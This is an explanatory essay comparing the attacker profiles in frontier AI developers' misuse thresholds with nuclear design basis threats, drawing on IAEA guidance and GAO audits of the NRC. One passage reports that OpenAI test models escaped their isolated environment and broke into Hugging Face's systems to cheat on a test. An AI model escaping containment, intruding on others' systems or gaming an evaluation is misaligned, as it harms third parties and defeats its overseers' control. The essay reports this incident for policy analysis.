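# The attackers assumed in frontier AI capability thresholds, compared with design basis threats

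## Capability thresholds and the attackers they assume

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which an AI developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards on a model. For deliberate misuse, developers often set the threshold by describing a kind of attacker, such as a person with a science degree and no specialist training, and then judging whether the model would give that attacker serious help. Nuclear security uses a similar but older description called the design basis threat, which is an official account of the adversary that a site's operator must design and test its protection against. Both fields base their requirements on a described attacker rather than on an estimate of how often attacks will occur.

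### Safety frameworks and what a threshold triggers

Developers publish their thresholds, along with the safeguards they plan, in company policies on severe risks called safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research nonprofit METR, traces the idea to 2023, when METR proposed it and the first developer tried it out. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a changelog that begins in September 2023. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) counted twelve developers with a published framework in April 2026. Zhang describes the frameworks as nested if-then commitments, in which a developer applies safeguards it named in advance if a model's tested ability crosses a line.

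"Safeguards" here means anything that stops or slows misuse. A model can refuse a request, and separate programs called classifiers can screen users' requests and the model's answers. The developer can monitor accounts and restrict access. It can also guard the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the other controls.

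OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches Critical needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach Critical, because it can find and exploit unknown security flaws. The framework may soon change, because Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was working on a new version. A second document, OpenAI (2026), explains how OpenAI's practices match new legal duties in California and the European Union, but OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

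Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns a model that could help people with a basic technical background make known kinds of weapon. CB-2 concerns a model that could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new kind. In the *System Card* (2026) for its September release, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 abilities but fell short of CB-2. It released the model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which has safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

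Deciding whether a model has passed a threshold is less mechanical than the word "trigger" suggests. Anthropic's policy says the company cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will show that a model has passed one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the November model had not reached CB-2, but asked what higher test result would have changed the verdict. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that separate evaluators with the same resources would reach the same determination. CB-2 does not appear to meet that standard.

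At Anthropic, at least, the consequences of crossing a threshold have also become less firm. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. If one developer pauses while others carry on, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

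### Harm by a person and harm by the model

Misuse involves a person who wants to do harm, whereas misalignment means that the model itself pursues something its developers and users did not intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that a perfectly obedient model can help a malicious user, and a disobedient one can break rules while trying to help.

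Developers treat malicious users and misaligned models as separate threats, up to a point. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned systems, and OpenAI lists safeguards against malicious users apart from safeguards against a misaligned model. This separation is hard to maintain in cybersecurity. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. OpenAI had not intended this, so there was no human attacker whose skill, money and motive could be described. The later measures in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), such as cutting training systems off from the internet, constrain the model regardless of who, if anyone, is using it.

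### A chemistry graduate, with and without a model

An invented case illustrates the remaining terms. A man with a chemistry degree, some savings and no accomplices wants to make a known chemical weapon and injure many people with it. This description of the assumed attacker's skill, resources, team and aim is an actor profile. Most developers write something similar, in varying detail, though they generally do not call it that.

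A threat model adds the steps between the attacker and the harm. The graduate has to choose an agent, get the ingredients, make the substance without poisoning himself, and release it where people are. He can fail at any step, and the threat model identifies those where an AI model might help him succeed. The AI model might explain why a procedure went wrong, for example, but it cannot supply the ingredients. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists what a threat model has to specify, including what the system can do, what the attacker does with it and what kinds of attacker might be involved. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* starts instead with a catastrophic outcome and then identifies the scenarios that could lead to it.

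CSIS pictures the same idea as a ladder that each actor climbs towards a gate, the point at which the harm becomes feasible for that actor. Some rungs are already there (a degree, a laboratory, money), AI can supply some of the others, and some stay missing. The result therefore depends heavily on the actor profile. If the graduate is replaced by an experienced weapons chemist, the model may add next to nothing because she could already do the work, and the same may be true for someone with no access to any laboratory, because he would still lack one.

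The baseline is whatever the graduate could use without the model: textbooks, a search engine, perhaps older AI models. Uplift is the increase in his chance of success over that baseline. If *p*₀ is his chance with the baseline tools and *p*₁ his chance with the model as well, then

uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀.

Say that he would succeed once in a thousand attempts with the baseline tools and ten times in a thousand with the model. The uplift is nine successes per thousand attempts. (These figures are made up. OpenAI and Anthropic write "meaningful" or "significantly" where a number would go.)

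The measured uplift also depends on the baseline. If last year's models, already on the market, would have given the graduate eight chances in a thousand, the new model adds only two when measured against them, instead of nine. He is just as dangerous as before, with ten chances in a thousand. A company that always measures against last year's models could therefore release a series of models whose individual uplifts are small but whose combined uplift is large.

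Both OpenAI and Anthropic guard against this by naming a year. For its High threshold in biology and chemistry, OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 wording refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But a fixed year overstates what the developer would achieve by withholding one model while similar ones stay on sale. Anthropic tries to address both problems by promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to what other developers' systems already make possible. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, calls the choice of baseline an open question.

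### Frequency limits and described adversaries

Uplift describes a single attempt and does not account for how many graduates are trying. It therefore cannot by itself yield a numerical limit on how often something may go wrong, which is the kind of safety requirement engineers often prefer.

Suppose a regulator requires that a cooling system fail no more than once in a million starts. Engineers can use failure records to show that they comply. If each of two pumps fails once in a thousand starts, for unrelated reasons, both fail together once in a million starts (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). The limit covers failures from any cause, including rust, bad wiring and tired operators, and anyone with the records can check the calculation.

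A saboteur can cut the cable that feeds both pumps, so that they fail together and the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies. If the owner strengthens one gate, he may try another, wait or give up, so the number of attempts depends on the protection it was supposed to help design. Past records are also a poor guide, because catastrophic attacks are rare and methods spread. Once somebody finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards, others can copy it with almost no effort. OpenAI notes in its framework that safeguards may have to reduce the risk of harms that have never happened. Anthropic declines to guarantee that its protections for CB-1 will always suffice, citing attackers who continually adapt. Attack frequency can still be estimated, but the estimate would be far less certain than the one for the pumps and could go out of date as soon as attackers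 learned something.

The alternative is to describe an adversary and require the defence to beat it. A site's owner can stage an exercise to find out whether the guards can stop four armed intruders, even if he does not know how often such a group will turn up. The exercise gives him no assurance about a fifth intruder, and somebody has to decide that the description stops at four. That decision includes a judgement about how likely larger groups are, even if nobody writes it down as a number.

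Capability thresholds for misuse resemble the described adversary more than the frequency limit, though frequency still plays a part. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes thresholds on risk from thresholds on what a model can do. It treats capability as an imperfect proxy for risk that is easier to evaluate, and adds that a developer could use a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold. OpenAI's wording comes close to this. It associates its High threshold in biology and chemistry with a significant rise in the "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks, but gives no figure for either. The frequency of attempts matters a good deal, because the same capability threshold can correspond to very different levels of risk. At the graduate's ten chances in a thousand, one serious attempt per decade means one expected success in a thousand years, while fifty attempts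 per year mean one every two years.

### "Implicit design basis" as an interpretation

Calling the actor profiles an implicit design basis is an interpretation that the developers have not offered. A search found no developer that applies the phrase "design basis threat" to misuse of its models, and the phrase does not appear in any of the attacker descriptions that Zhang copied from the published policies. A company might still use it in private.

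The reading fits best where Anthropic discusses how well an AI developer should protect a model that has reached CB-2. Anthropic recommends safeguards that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably, and it bases the level of security for the weights on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible system of governance. Both standards set the level of protection by describing an attacker, which is very close to what a design basis threat does for a nuclear site.

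Most actor profiles in capability thresholds, however, describe whom the model might help, whereas a design basis threat describes whom the protection must stop. These need not be the same person. The chemistry graduate needs chemistry to make his weapon, but to get past a classifier he needs some skill with prompts, or a jailbreak that a stranger has posted online. A developer that considered only the graduate's own abilities could easily underestimate the attacks its safeguards will face. Companies also write their actor profiles themselves, while the design basis threat is an official document.

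Whether the comparison is useful depends on three questions. The first is whether the actor profiles can serve as a design basis threat, which would mean that they specify what a developer's safeguards must withstand and that someone else can check. The second is who sets the profiles and who can change them. The third is what the people who write them would need to learn about real attackers.

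## How a design basis threat works in nuclear security

A design basis threat is one document in a longer process, which starts with intelligence work and leads to mock attacks on the site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes non-binding guidance on this process for its member states. In its recommendations on physical protection (INFCIRC/225/Revision 5), the agency asks each state to base its requirements for nuclear sites on a threat assessment or a design basis threat. A later guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (Nuclear Security Series No. 10-G, 2021), sets out the steps.

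The guide defines a design basis threat as the characteristics of insiders or outsiders who might attempt theft or sabotage. Operators use this description to design and evaluate their protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, has a similar definition but also requires a plant's protection to defend against the described adversary "with high assurance".

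### From intelligence to a chosen adversary

The process begins with a national threat assessment. The IAEA wants intelligence agencies, police, armed forces, ministries and the nuclear regulator to take part. They collect reports of past attacks, including those on other kinds of target, and judge how reliable each report is. They then describe every credible adversary under twenty headings, including motive, willingness to die, funding, computer skills and local sympathisers. The IAEA asks them to include abilities that no adversary has yet shown, because protection designed only for known threats may fail against later ones. It also asks them to consider how likely an attack is and how often attacks might occur.

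One authority must then turn this survey into a description operators can use. It identifies the targets where an attack could cause unacceptable radiological harm, and drops any adversary that lacks the ability to cause such harm or that has neither the motive nor the intention. Under the guide, officials should not drop an adversary because a site's existing fences would stop it, since the operator might remove the fences once the official threat no longer justified them. They should also be slow to drop a highly capable group merely because it seems uninterested. They should record the reason for each exclusion so they can reconsider it if new information arrives.

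The authority groups the remaining adversaries into types, such as terrorists or criminals. The traits assigned to each type must be ones that could realistically occur together, so the authority cannot simply combine the worst features of every group. Officials may then adjust the assumed abilities on policy grounds, raising them to allow for poor intelligence or future growth in the threat, or lowering them if the protection would cost society more than it is worth. They adapt the result to particular sites and consult those affected before the authority settles the text. A design basis threat therefore combines a forecast with a decision about how much protection to require.

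In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, examined how the NRC made these choices after the attacks of September 2001. The NRC's analysts had little intelligence about nuclear plants in particular, so they had to extrapolate from attacks elsewhere. They based the number of attackers on the usual size of terrorist cells worldwide. They considered a larger number but rejected it because they thought the authorities would be more likely to detect a larger cell before it struck. For weapons and tactics, they looked at how often terrorists had used each one, in what kind of country and against what kind of target. They left out infiltration by air because terrorists had rarely used it against fixed sites.

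These judgements of likelihood shape a design basis threat but do not appear in it. The model in the IAEA's guide has spaces for the attackers' number, weapons and funding, but not for how often they attack.

### What the US rule makes public

The public version of the American design basis threat is section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the *Purpose and scope* section of the rules on physical protection of nuclear plants and materials. It covers theft of material usable in a weapon and sabotage that would release radiation. As of 16 July 2026, it describes the adversary as follows.

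| Feature | Public description |
|---|---|
| Modes of attack | Force, stealth or deception, including diversions. One group at one entry point, several groups at several, groups together with individuals, or individuals at separate points |
| Number of attackers | Not given |
| Training and commitment | Well trained, with military skills, dedicated, and willing to kill or be killed |
| Knowledge | Enough to identify the equipment or locations they need |
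| Inside help | Passive (giving information), active (opening doors, disabling alarms, joining the violence), or both. An internal threat is also a separate item |
| Weapons | Includes hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and good accuracy at long range |
| Equipment | Whatever attackers can carry by hand, including explosives and incapacitating agents |
| Vehicles | Land and water vehicles for transport. Vehicle bombs on land or water, alone or together with an assault |
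| Cyber | "A cyber attack", with no further detail |

This table gives neither the size of the bomb nor the number of attackers, so an engineer could not design a barrier from it. The NRC sends those details to the plants separately. In April 2003, for example, it issued orders with a fuller description, which it treats as "safeguards information" and withholds from the public. It also withholds each plant's security plan and exercise results. A terrorist group that had the details of the adversary would know how large a force the guards must be able to stop. The IAEA also recommends that states protect these details.

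However, GAO noted that secrecy made it hard for the NRC to answer public doubts about whether plants were secure enough. The published wording is also a poor guide to how demanding the full threat is. The sections on sabotage and theft are now almost identical, but in 2006 the NRC's threat for sites with weapons-usable material was more stringent than the one for power plants. The difference presumably lies in the unpublished details. Outsiders with the right access can still check those details. GAO's auditors had that access and wrote a classified version of their report alongside the public one.

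Some older figures are widely known. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that the NRC's design basis threat in the 1990s was a single team of three attackers, helped by one insider who would supply information but take no part in the attack.

### Where the operator's duty ends

Some adversaries are too strong for an operator's guards, so the IAEA asks each state to choose a level of adversary capability above which the state is mainly responsible for the response. The design basis threat describes adversaries below that level. The state has to plan for those above it, though the operator may still have to help. The choice of level depends on the threat, the cost, and the effect on operations.

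In the United States, part of this cut-off comes from another rule, 10 CFR 50.13, which excuses plants from defending against attacks by an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. The rule dates from 1967, before the first design basis threat. NRC officials told GAO that it was meant to address a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida.

The wording does not settle whether a terrorist group could be such an enemy. When the NRC revised its design basis threat in 2003, it did not use the provision to excuse plants from defending against al-Qaeda. It relied instead on the looser principle that a private security force cannot reasonably be expected to defend against every threat. The commissioners left defense against air attack, for example, mainly to the federal government. GAO found that they had set no criteria for what was reasonable or who counted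 as an enemy. NRC analysts had recommended including two weapons in the threat. In the vote, one commissioner regarded these weapons as signs of an enemy of the United States, while another wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably cope with them. The commission removed both weapons from the threat.

Operators still have duties for threats beyond the design basis, mostly to limit the damage. By 2006, the NRC required plants to take readily available steps to reduce the consequences of an air attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) adds that a March 2009 rule required reactors to have procedures for specific aircraft threats.

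### The protection plan and the Sandia formula

The operator then works out specific ways the described adversary could attack its site. In the IAEA's guidance, each of these scenarios specifies the attackers' route, the time they would need to get through each barrier and the chance that sensors would detect them. The operator designs its defences to defeat these attacks and sends the plan to the regulator for approval. For less dangerous materials, the regulator may keep the threat information to itself and prescribe the security measures.

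Because operators design their own defences, sites facing the same adversary can protect themselves differently. One of the four plants GAO visited after the 2003 revision had a lot of open land, so it added sensors far from the reactor to detect intruders early. Another placed guards in bullet-resistant positions inside, at points that attackers would have to pass, partly because guards stationed outside on one side of the site might have received more radiation.

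Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, teaches a standard formula for assessing such defences:

risk = P(attack) × (1 − P(effective)) × consequence

where

P(effective) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation).

Interruption means that guards reach the attackers before the attackers finish their task. If attackers need eight minutes after the first alarm to reach a vital pump, guards who can get there in five minutes will interrupt them. Guards who need ten minutes will arrive too late, even if they could have won the fight. Neutralisation means that guards who arrive in time stop the attackers.

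Suppose that guards have a 0.9 chance of arriving in time and, if they do, a 0.8 chance of stopping the attack. Then

P(effective) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72,

and the chance that the defence fails is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

P(attack) is the hard number to find, for the reasons that make past records a poor guide to sabotage. Analysts can avoid estimating it by setting it to 1, which means assuming that the attack takes place:

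conditional risk = 1 × 0.28 × consequence.

The owner can use this result to compare defences without knowing whether or when anyone will attack. For example, if better training raised the chance of neutralisation from 0.8 to 0.9, P(effective) would rise to 0.81 and the chance of failure would fall to 0.19. The owner could then compare that gain with the gain from a thicker wall.

But 0.28 assumes that an attack occurs, so the chance of a disaster in a given year would also depend on how often attacks happen. The figure applies only to the adversary in the calculation. If the number of attackers doubled, the guards' chance of stopping them would probably fall below 0.8. Setting P(attack) to 1 therefore removes the likelihood of an attack from the formula, but likelihood still matters when choosing which adversary to assume.

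### Force-on-force exercises

The NRC tests the finished defences with mock attacks, in what it calls force-on-force inspections. When GAO described them in 2006, an inspection usually consisted of three mock attacks over three days, and the NRC had just begun to inspect each site every three years instead of every eight. In each attack, a professional team tried to reach a set of equipment whose destruction would release radioactive material. The team was limited to the numbers, weapons, explosives and tactics in the design basis threat, and both sides carried laser equipment that simulated gunfire.

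In one inspection that GAO's auditors observed, some or all of the attackers entered the protected area in each of the three exercises, even though the site had cameras, concrete barriers and bullet-resistant posts. In two of the exercises, attackers reached their targets, though it was unclear whether guards had "killed" them first. The NRC concluded that it could not validate the site's strategy in those two exercises. The company said it then spent $37 million in six months. It raised the guard posts, demolished buildings that gave attackers cover and put more guards near the vital equipment. When the NRC repeated the inspection, it found the defence adequate.

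An exercise that the guards win is weaker evidence than one they lose. Sites knew the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead, and in the inspections that GAO observed, the mock attack usually started soon after the agreed period began. At one site, an employee's gestures during a safety walk may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would choose. Exercises also ended as soon as the guards won, so an early victory left the inner layers of defence untested. Sites supplied the controllers who observed the participants, and one site used volunteers with no background in security. The NRC told GAO that it had changed some procedures and instructed inspectors to watch for signs of advance knowledge.

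Three exercises are also too few to measure a probability. If each were an independent trial, a site whose true effectiveness was 0.72 would win all three about 37 percent of the time (0.72³). The exercises are more useful for finding weaknesses, such as guards who fire from too far away, than for establishing that a site provides "high assurance".

### Slow revision after September 2001

The IAEA suggests reviewing a design basis threat every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if an attack anywhere changes the threat assessment. NRC analysts reviewed theirs twice a year, but the commission revised it only twice between the late 1970s and 2006. It added a vehicle bomb after two incidents in 1993, the bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, and revised the threat again after the attacks of September 2001.

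Until then, the NRC's design basis threat had rested on assumptions from the 1970s. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the conventional wisdom was that intelligence agencies would detect any conspiracy of more than a few people, and that terrorists were not willing to die. The 19 hijackers in the September 11 attacks showed that both assumptions were wrong. The NRC did not order plants to defend against a stronger adversary until 29 April 2003, and it gave them until 29 October 2004, more than three years after the attacks, to put their new defences in place. By November 2005, the NRC had tested 20 of the 65 sites against the new threat.

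Writing the change into the general regulations took longer still. Congress ordered a new rule in 2005, and the NRC (2005) published a proposal that November. The Congressional Research Service (2006) listed the proposal's main additions, including attackers in several teams, water vehicles and a vehicle bomb coordinated with another assault. The NRC published the final rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2007), on 19 March 2007, five and a half years after the attacks. In the meantime, the 2003 orders imposed similar requirements on existing plants.

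World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* noted that the final rule covered attacks by land, water and the internet but not by air. The text in force in July 2026 keeps the 2007 additions and still omits aircraft. It also applies to plants licensed under part 53 of the regulations, a newer licensing route.

The Department of Energy, which oversees the sites that hold US nuclear weapons and their materials, was no faster to update its own design basis threat. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004) found that the department took almost two years to replace its 1999 version, partly because the intelligence agencies' assessment of terrorist threats to weapons sites arrived nine months late. Officials at the department and the intelligence agencies also argued over how large a future attack might be and whether there was money to defend against it. Until May 2003, the department required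 its sites to defend only against the adversary assumed in 1999, which its own officials knew was obsolete.

The new adversary force was larger than the old one, but in most cases smaller than the one in the intelligence assessment. The department prepared for a force near the lower end of the agencies' range only at sites and operations that handled nuclear weapons. It defended the difference by citing its own experts' view of the most credible near-term threats. GAO doubted that some sites could meet even this standard by the 2006 deadline.

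Within hours of the attacks, the department's sites had raised their general level of alert, with more guards, heavier weapons and more vehicle searches. This cost each site between $18,000 and $200,000 a week in unplanned spending, and the overtime led to fatigue and less training. Raising alert levels can cover part of the gap while officials revise the design basis threat, as the IAEA also recommends. But at most sites the department had not tested the extra measures with its usual computer models and full-scale exercises, so nobody knew how much protection they added.

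### Industry influence on the 2003 revision

The companies that pay for protection also have a view on how strong the adversary should be. In January 2003, the NRC sent a draft of its revised design basis threat to the nuclear industry, other federal agencies and state governments. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, several weapons and an insider who would take part in violence. It said defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first, and up to $2 million a year afterwards.

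NRC analysts then reduced the bomb to the size the association had proposed and removed several weapons. They kept the violent insider and one weapon that the association had opposed and that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s. The commissioners later removed that weapon too, and allowed plants to use background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations to make an active insider less likely.

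GAO found the NRC's process "generally logical and well defined". It did not conclude that the industry had dictated the result, but said that the way the NRC obtained comments made it appear that the agency had based changes on what the industry considered feasible. NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of intelligence and of which defences were reasonable. They said they had consulted the industry while analysing the threat in order to save time after the attacks.

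That explains the timing, but the same analysts judged the evidence and heard the objections, so outsiders could not easily tell which had changed their minds. GAO also noted that the analysts had made changes the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, given for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, went further and spoke of "inappropriate influence" by the industry. GAO's evidence supports suspicion more than it supports that charge.

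Energy Department officials used similar intelligence to set the number of attackers, but they included weapons that the NRC had left out, even in their threat for sites where the main danger was sabotage. Defending against those weapons would have required substantial extra measures at power plants. Similar evidence could therefore support a stronger assumed adversary, although the comparison is partial and does not show which agency was right.

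GAO recommended that a separate NRC office handle comments from industry, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what private guards could reasonably face. It did not object to the commissioners weighing cost or feasibility, but it wanted the threat assessment finished first, so that a reader with access could see what the commissioners had changed and why. The NRC argued that detailed criteria would restrict the commissioners' discretion and that their voting records already explained their decisions. It accepted part of the recommendation on industry comments. GAO later recorded that the threat analysts now give senior managers an initial assessment before they take on any responsibility for outside comments, and that another branch evaluates those comments first.

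### Minimum compliance

A fixed adversary can encourage operators to prepare for that adversary and nothing stronger. If a plant keeps its licence by being able to stop the described force, the regulator gives its owner no further reward for preparing for a larger one. GAO warned that because plants had designed their security around the design basis threat, their ability to defend themselves was "essentially limited" to attacks similar to it.

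In two of the exercises in the failed inspection, for example, guards left their outer posts and moved inside once they had accounted for the number of attackers in the design basis threat. This left unguarded a gap that the attackers had made in the perimeter. The guards could be sure that nobody else was coming because it was an exercise, but in a real attack another intruder could have walked through the gap.

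The IAEA's *Design Basis Threat Helps Strengthen Physical Protection Systems* states that a specified threat helps make protection effective "without being overdesigned" and gives a state a consistent basis for its requirements at every site. Without a limit on the assumed threat, an operator could never know whether it had done enough, and a regulator would have no fixed standard for judging its protection inadequate. For new facilities, the IAEA suggests that states consider including a margin by designing against a stronger adversary than the current assessment indicates, because adding protection later may cost more.

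Operators sometimes exceed the minimum requirements. Three of the four plants that GAO visited had more guards on duty than the NRC required for responding to attacks. One of the four had added intrusion sensors that were not required, and some vehicle barriers stood farther out than necessary for the bomb size assumed in the design basis threat. However, four plants are a small sample, and owners may build in a margin just to be sure of passing the next inspection.

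The reply justifies having a limit, but not training guards to rely on it. Mock attacks that sometimes used more attackers than the design basis threat describes would discourage that reliance. By 2006, the NRC had approved exercises that went beyond the design basis threat, but only as a voluntary option for plants that had clearly won their first two exercises.

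## The attackers described in developers' thresholds

Most thresholds for chemical and biological weapons describe one of two attackers. One is a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a known weapon. The other is an expert, or a well-funded team, that wants to develop a new one. These descriptions are usually a sentence or two with a few footnotes, far shorter than a design basis threat.

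The table below gives the wording of four developers' thresholds. Anthropic last revised its policy in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April 2026. OpenAI wrote its definitions in April 2025. It still used the same levels on 30 October 2026, when it released a biology model that it rated High, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

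| Developer, document and threshold | Skill | Resources | Weapon | Baseline | Harm level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy 3.4, July 2026, CB-1 | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not given | Known chemical or biological | Not given | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, same document, CB-2 | Recent PhDs from leading programmes | Millions of dollars | New chemical or biological | Best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
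| OpenAI, framework version 2, April 2025, High | Basic relevant technical background | Not given | Known biological or chemical | Tools of 2021 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, same document, Critical | Expert | Not given | New and highly dangerous | Not given | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Google DeepMind, framework 3.1, April 2026, critical level | Not given | Low to medium | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | No generative AI | "Severe" |
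| Google DeepMind, same document, tracked level | Not given | Low to medium | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | No generative AI | "Significant but not severe" |
| Meta, framework version 2, April 2026, outcome 1 | Low or moderate | Small cells, no budget given | Known, medium-impact, biological or chemical | No general-purpose AI | Large-scale and devastating |
| Meta, same document, outcome 2 | High | Well-resourced group | High-impact, equivalent to known agents | No general-purpose AI | Large-scale and devastating |
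| Meta, same document, outcome 3 | High | Extensive | High-impact biological, with new capabilities | No general-purpose AI | Large-scale and devastating |

Some entries come from definitions that cover a whole framework. For example, OpenAI's figures for High come from its general definition of severe harm, and Meta's baseline and harm level come from its criteria for choosing which outcomes to include. Meta's three outcomes, labelled CB 1 to CB 3, do not correspond to Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2.

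### Beginners and known weapons

Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. OpenAI calls the attacker in its High threshold a "novice", which is slightly misleading because the word covers anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". A chemistry graduate fits both descriptions, but a mathematics graduate may fit only Anthropic's, since a mathematics degree is hardly relevant to making a nerve agent.

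OpenAI's novice has to create the weapon, while Anthropic's beginner has to create or obtain one and then deploy it. A model that helped with the chemistry but not with the release could therefore reach High without reaching CB-1. This difference may be smaller in practice, because both definitions leave a lot to the evaluators' judgement.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document on its legal duties, repeats the novice definition and gives examples of the help involved. At the tier that matches High, the model's answers resemble a conversation with a specialist and enable the user to fix problems. A non-specialist would struggle to find the same information online or in manuals.

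However, the tier below also includes troubleshooting and step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, so the kind of answer does not separate the two tiers. Who can act on the answer is a more useful distinction, because the lower tier includes information that only an expert could use.

A less skilled attacker needs more help, so a model has to be more capable before it reaches a threshold that assumes such an attacker. Assuming less skill therefore does not necessarily make a capability threshold stricter. In nuclear security, by contrast, a stronger assumed adversary calls for at least as much protection as a weaker one.

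The abilities that Meta lists for its outcomes suggest that a model could help skilled people before it could help beginners. To help beginners make a known weapon, a model might need graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty. It might also have to explain technical material to non-experts and know how to make an attack more likely to succeed. For a skilled group that wants to scale up production, Meta lists only the specialist knowledge, though its lists are examples rather than full requirements. A developer that wants an early warning should therefore also consider more skilled attackers, up to the point where they no longer need the model.

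### Expert teams and new weapons

Of the four developers' thresholds, Anthropic's CB-2 has the most detailed profile of the attacker, though most of the detail is in footnotes. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading international programmes. It says it chose the kind of team that would be realistic for actual attackers.

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold assumes a highly capable team that lacks a world-leading specialist. Anthropic suggests that there are hundreds of these specialists worldwide. A model reaches the threshold if it can take the specialist's place, so that the team can design and test a new agent, prepare it for use and spread it.

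The attacker in OpenAI's Critical threshold is "an expert". The definition specifies no field, budget or team size, so it could cover a lone virologist or the head of a large laboratory. It is more specific about the weapon, which must be comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's most dangerous class. OpenAI describes these agents as having high mortality and spreading easily.

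A model also reaches Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention, whether the threat is new or already regulated by governments. Anyone with access to the model and the equipment could then be the attacker, regardless of skill.

Anthropic and OpenAI both include chemical weapons in these categories, but the harm levels fit mainly biological weapons. A chemical agent does not spread from person to person, so it is hard to see how one could cause as much harm as a pandemic. Meta's outcome for new weapons covers only biological ones. An expert chemist developing a new agent is therefore almost absent from the profiles. OpenAI also prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for both kinds of weapon, so it judges how much a model could help the chemistry graduate largely from those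 results.

Meta requires less help from the model than Anthropic does. Its outcome for new weapons applies if a model can "meaningfully accelerate" the work of a group with extensive resources. Suppose such a group could develop a new agent in six years without AI and in three with it. The model would probably count under Meta's wording, but it might not count under Anthropic's CB-2, because the group could already do the work and had all the specialists it needed.

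### Skilled groups and known weapons

An experienced group that wants to make a known weapon fits neither usual profile. It is more skilled than the attackers in CB-1 and High, while its weapon is not new enough for CB-2 or the expert part of Critical. OpenAI places a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest tier of its governance framework.

Of the four developers, only Meta describes this group explicitly. Its second outcome concerns well-resourced, highly skilled people who obtain a high-impact agent and scale up production, or who upgrade a weaker agent until it matches a known one.

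The omission matters most if a model can help experts before it can help beginners. It matters less once a model has crossed the lower threshold, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models have, because safeguards meant for beginners also hinder experts. But experts may ask different questions. For CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, which suggests that the protections for CB-1 do not cover everything an expert team would want.

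### Skill, money and materials

The attackers in most of these documents differ mainly in skill. Amazon and Microsoft also describe attackers by skill, according to a table of cyber thresholds compiled by the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon's attacker has an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive hacking. Microsoft's top level includes both a low-skilled attacker and a "well-resourced and expert" one. The table includes wording that Meta has since replaced, so Amazon and Microsoft may also have changed theirs.

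Google DeepMind's profile instead refers to "low to medium resourced actors", without specifying whether resources include expertise as well as money and equipment. If they don't, a rich chemistry graduate would fit CB-1 and High but could fall outside Google DeepMind's profile. A skilled virologist with little money would fit Google DeepMind's profile but not the beginner profiles. She would also lack the resources that Meta assumes for skilled groups, and she would not fit the expert profiles if she wanted to make a known agent.

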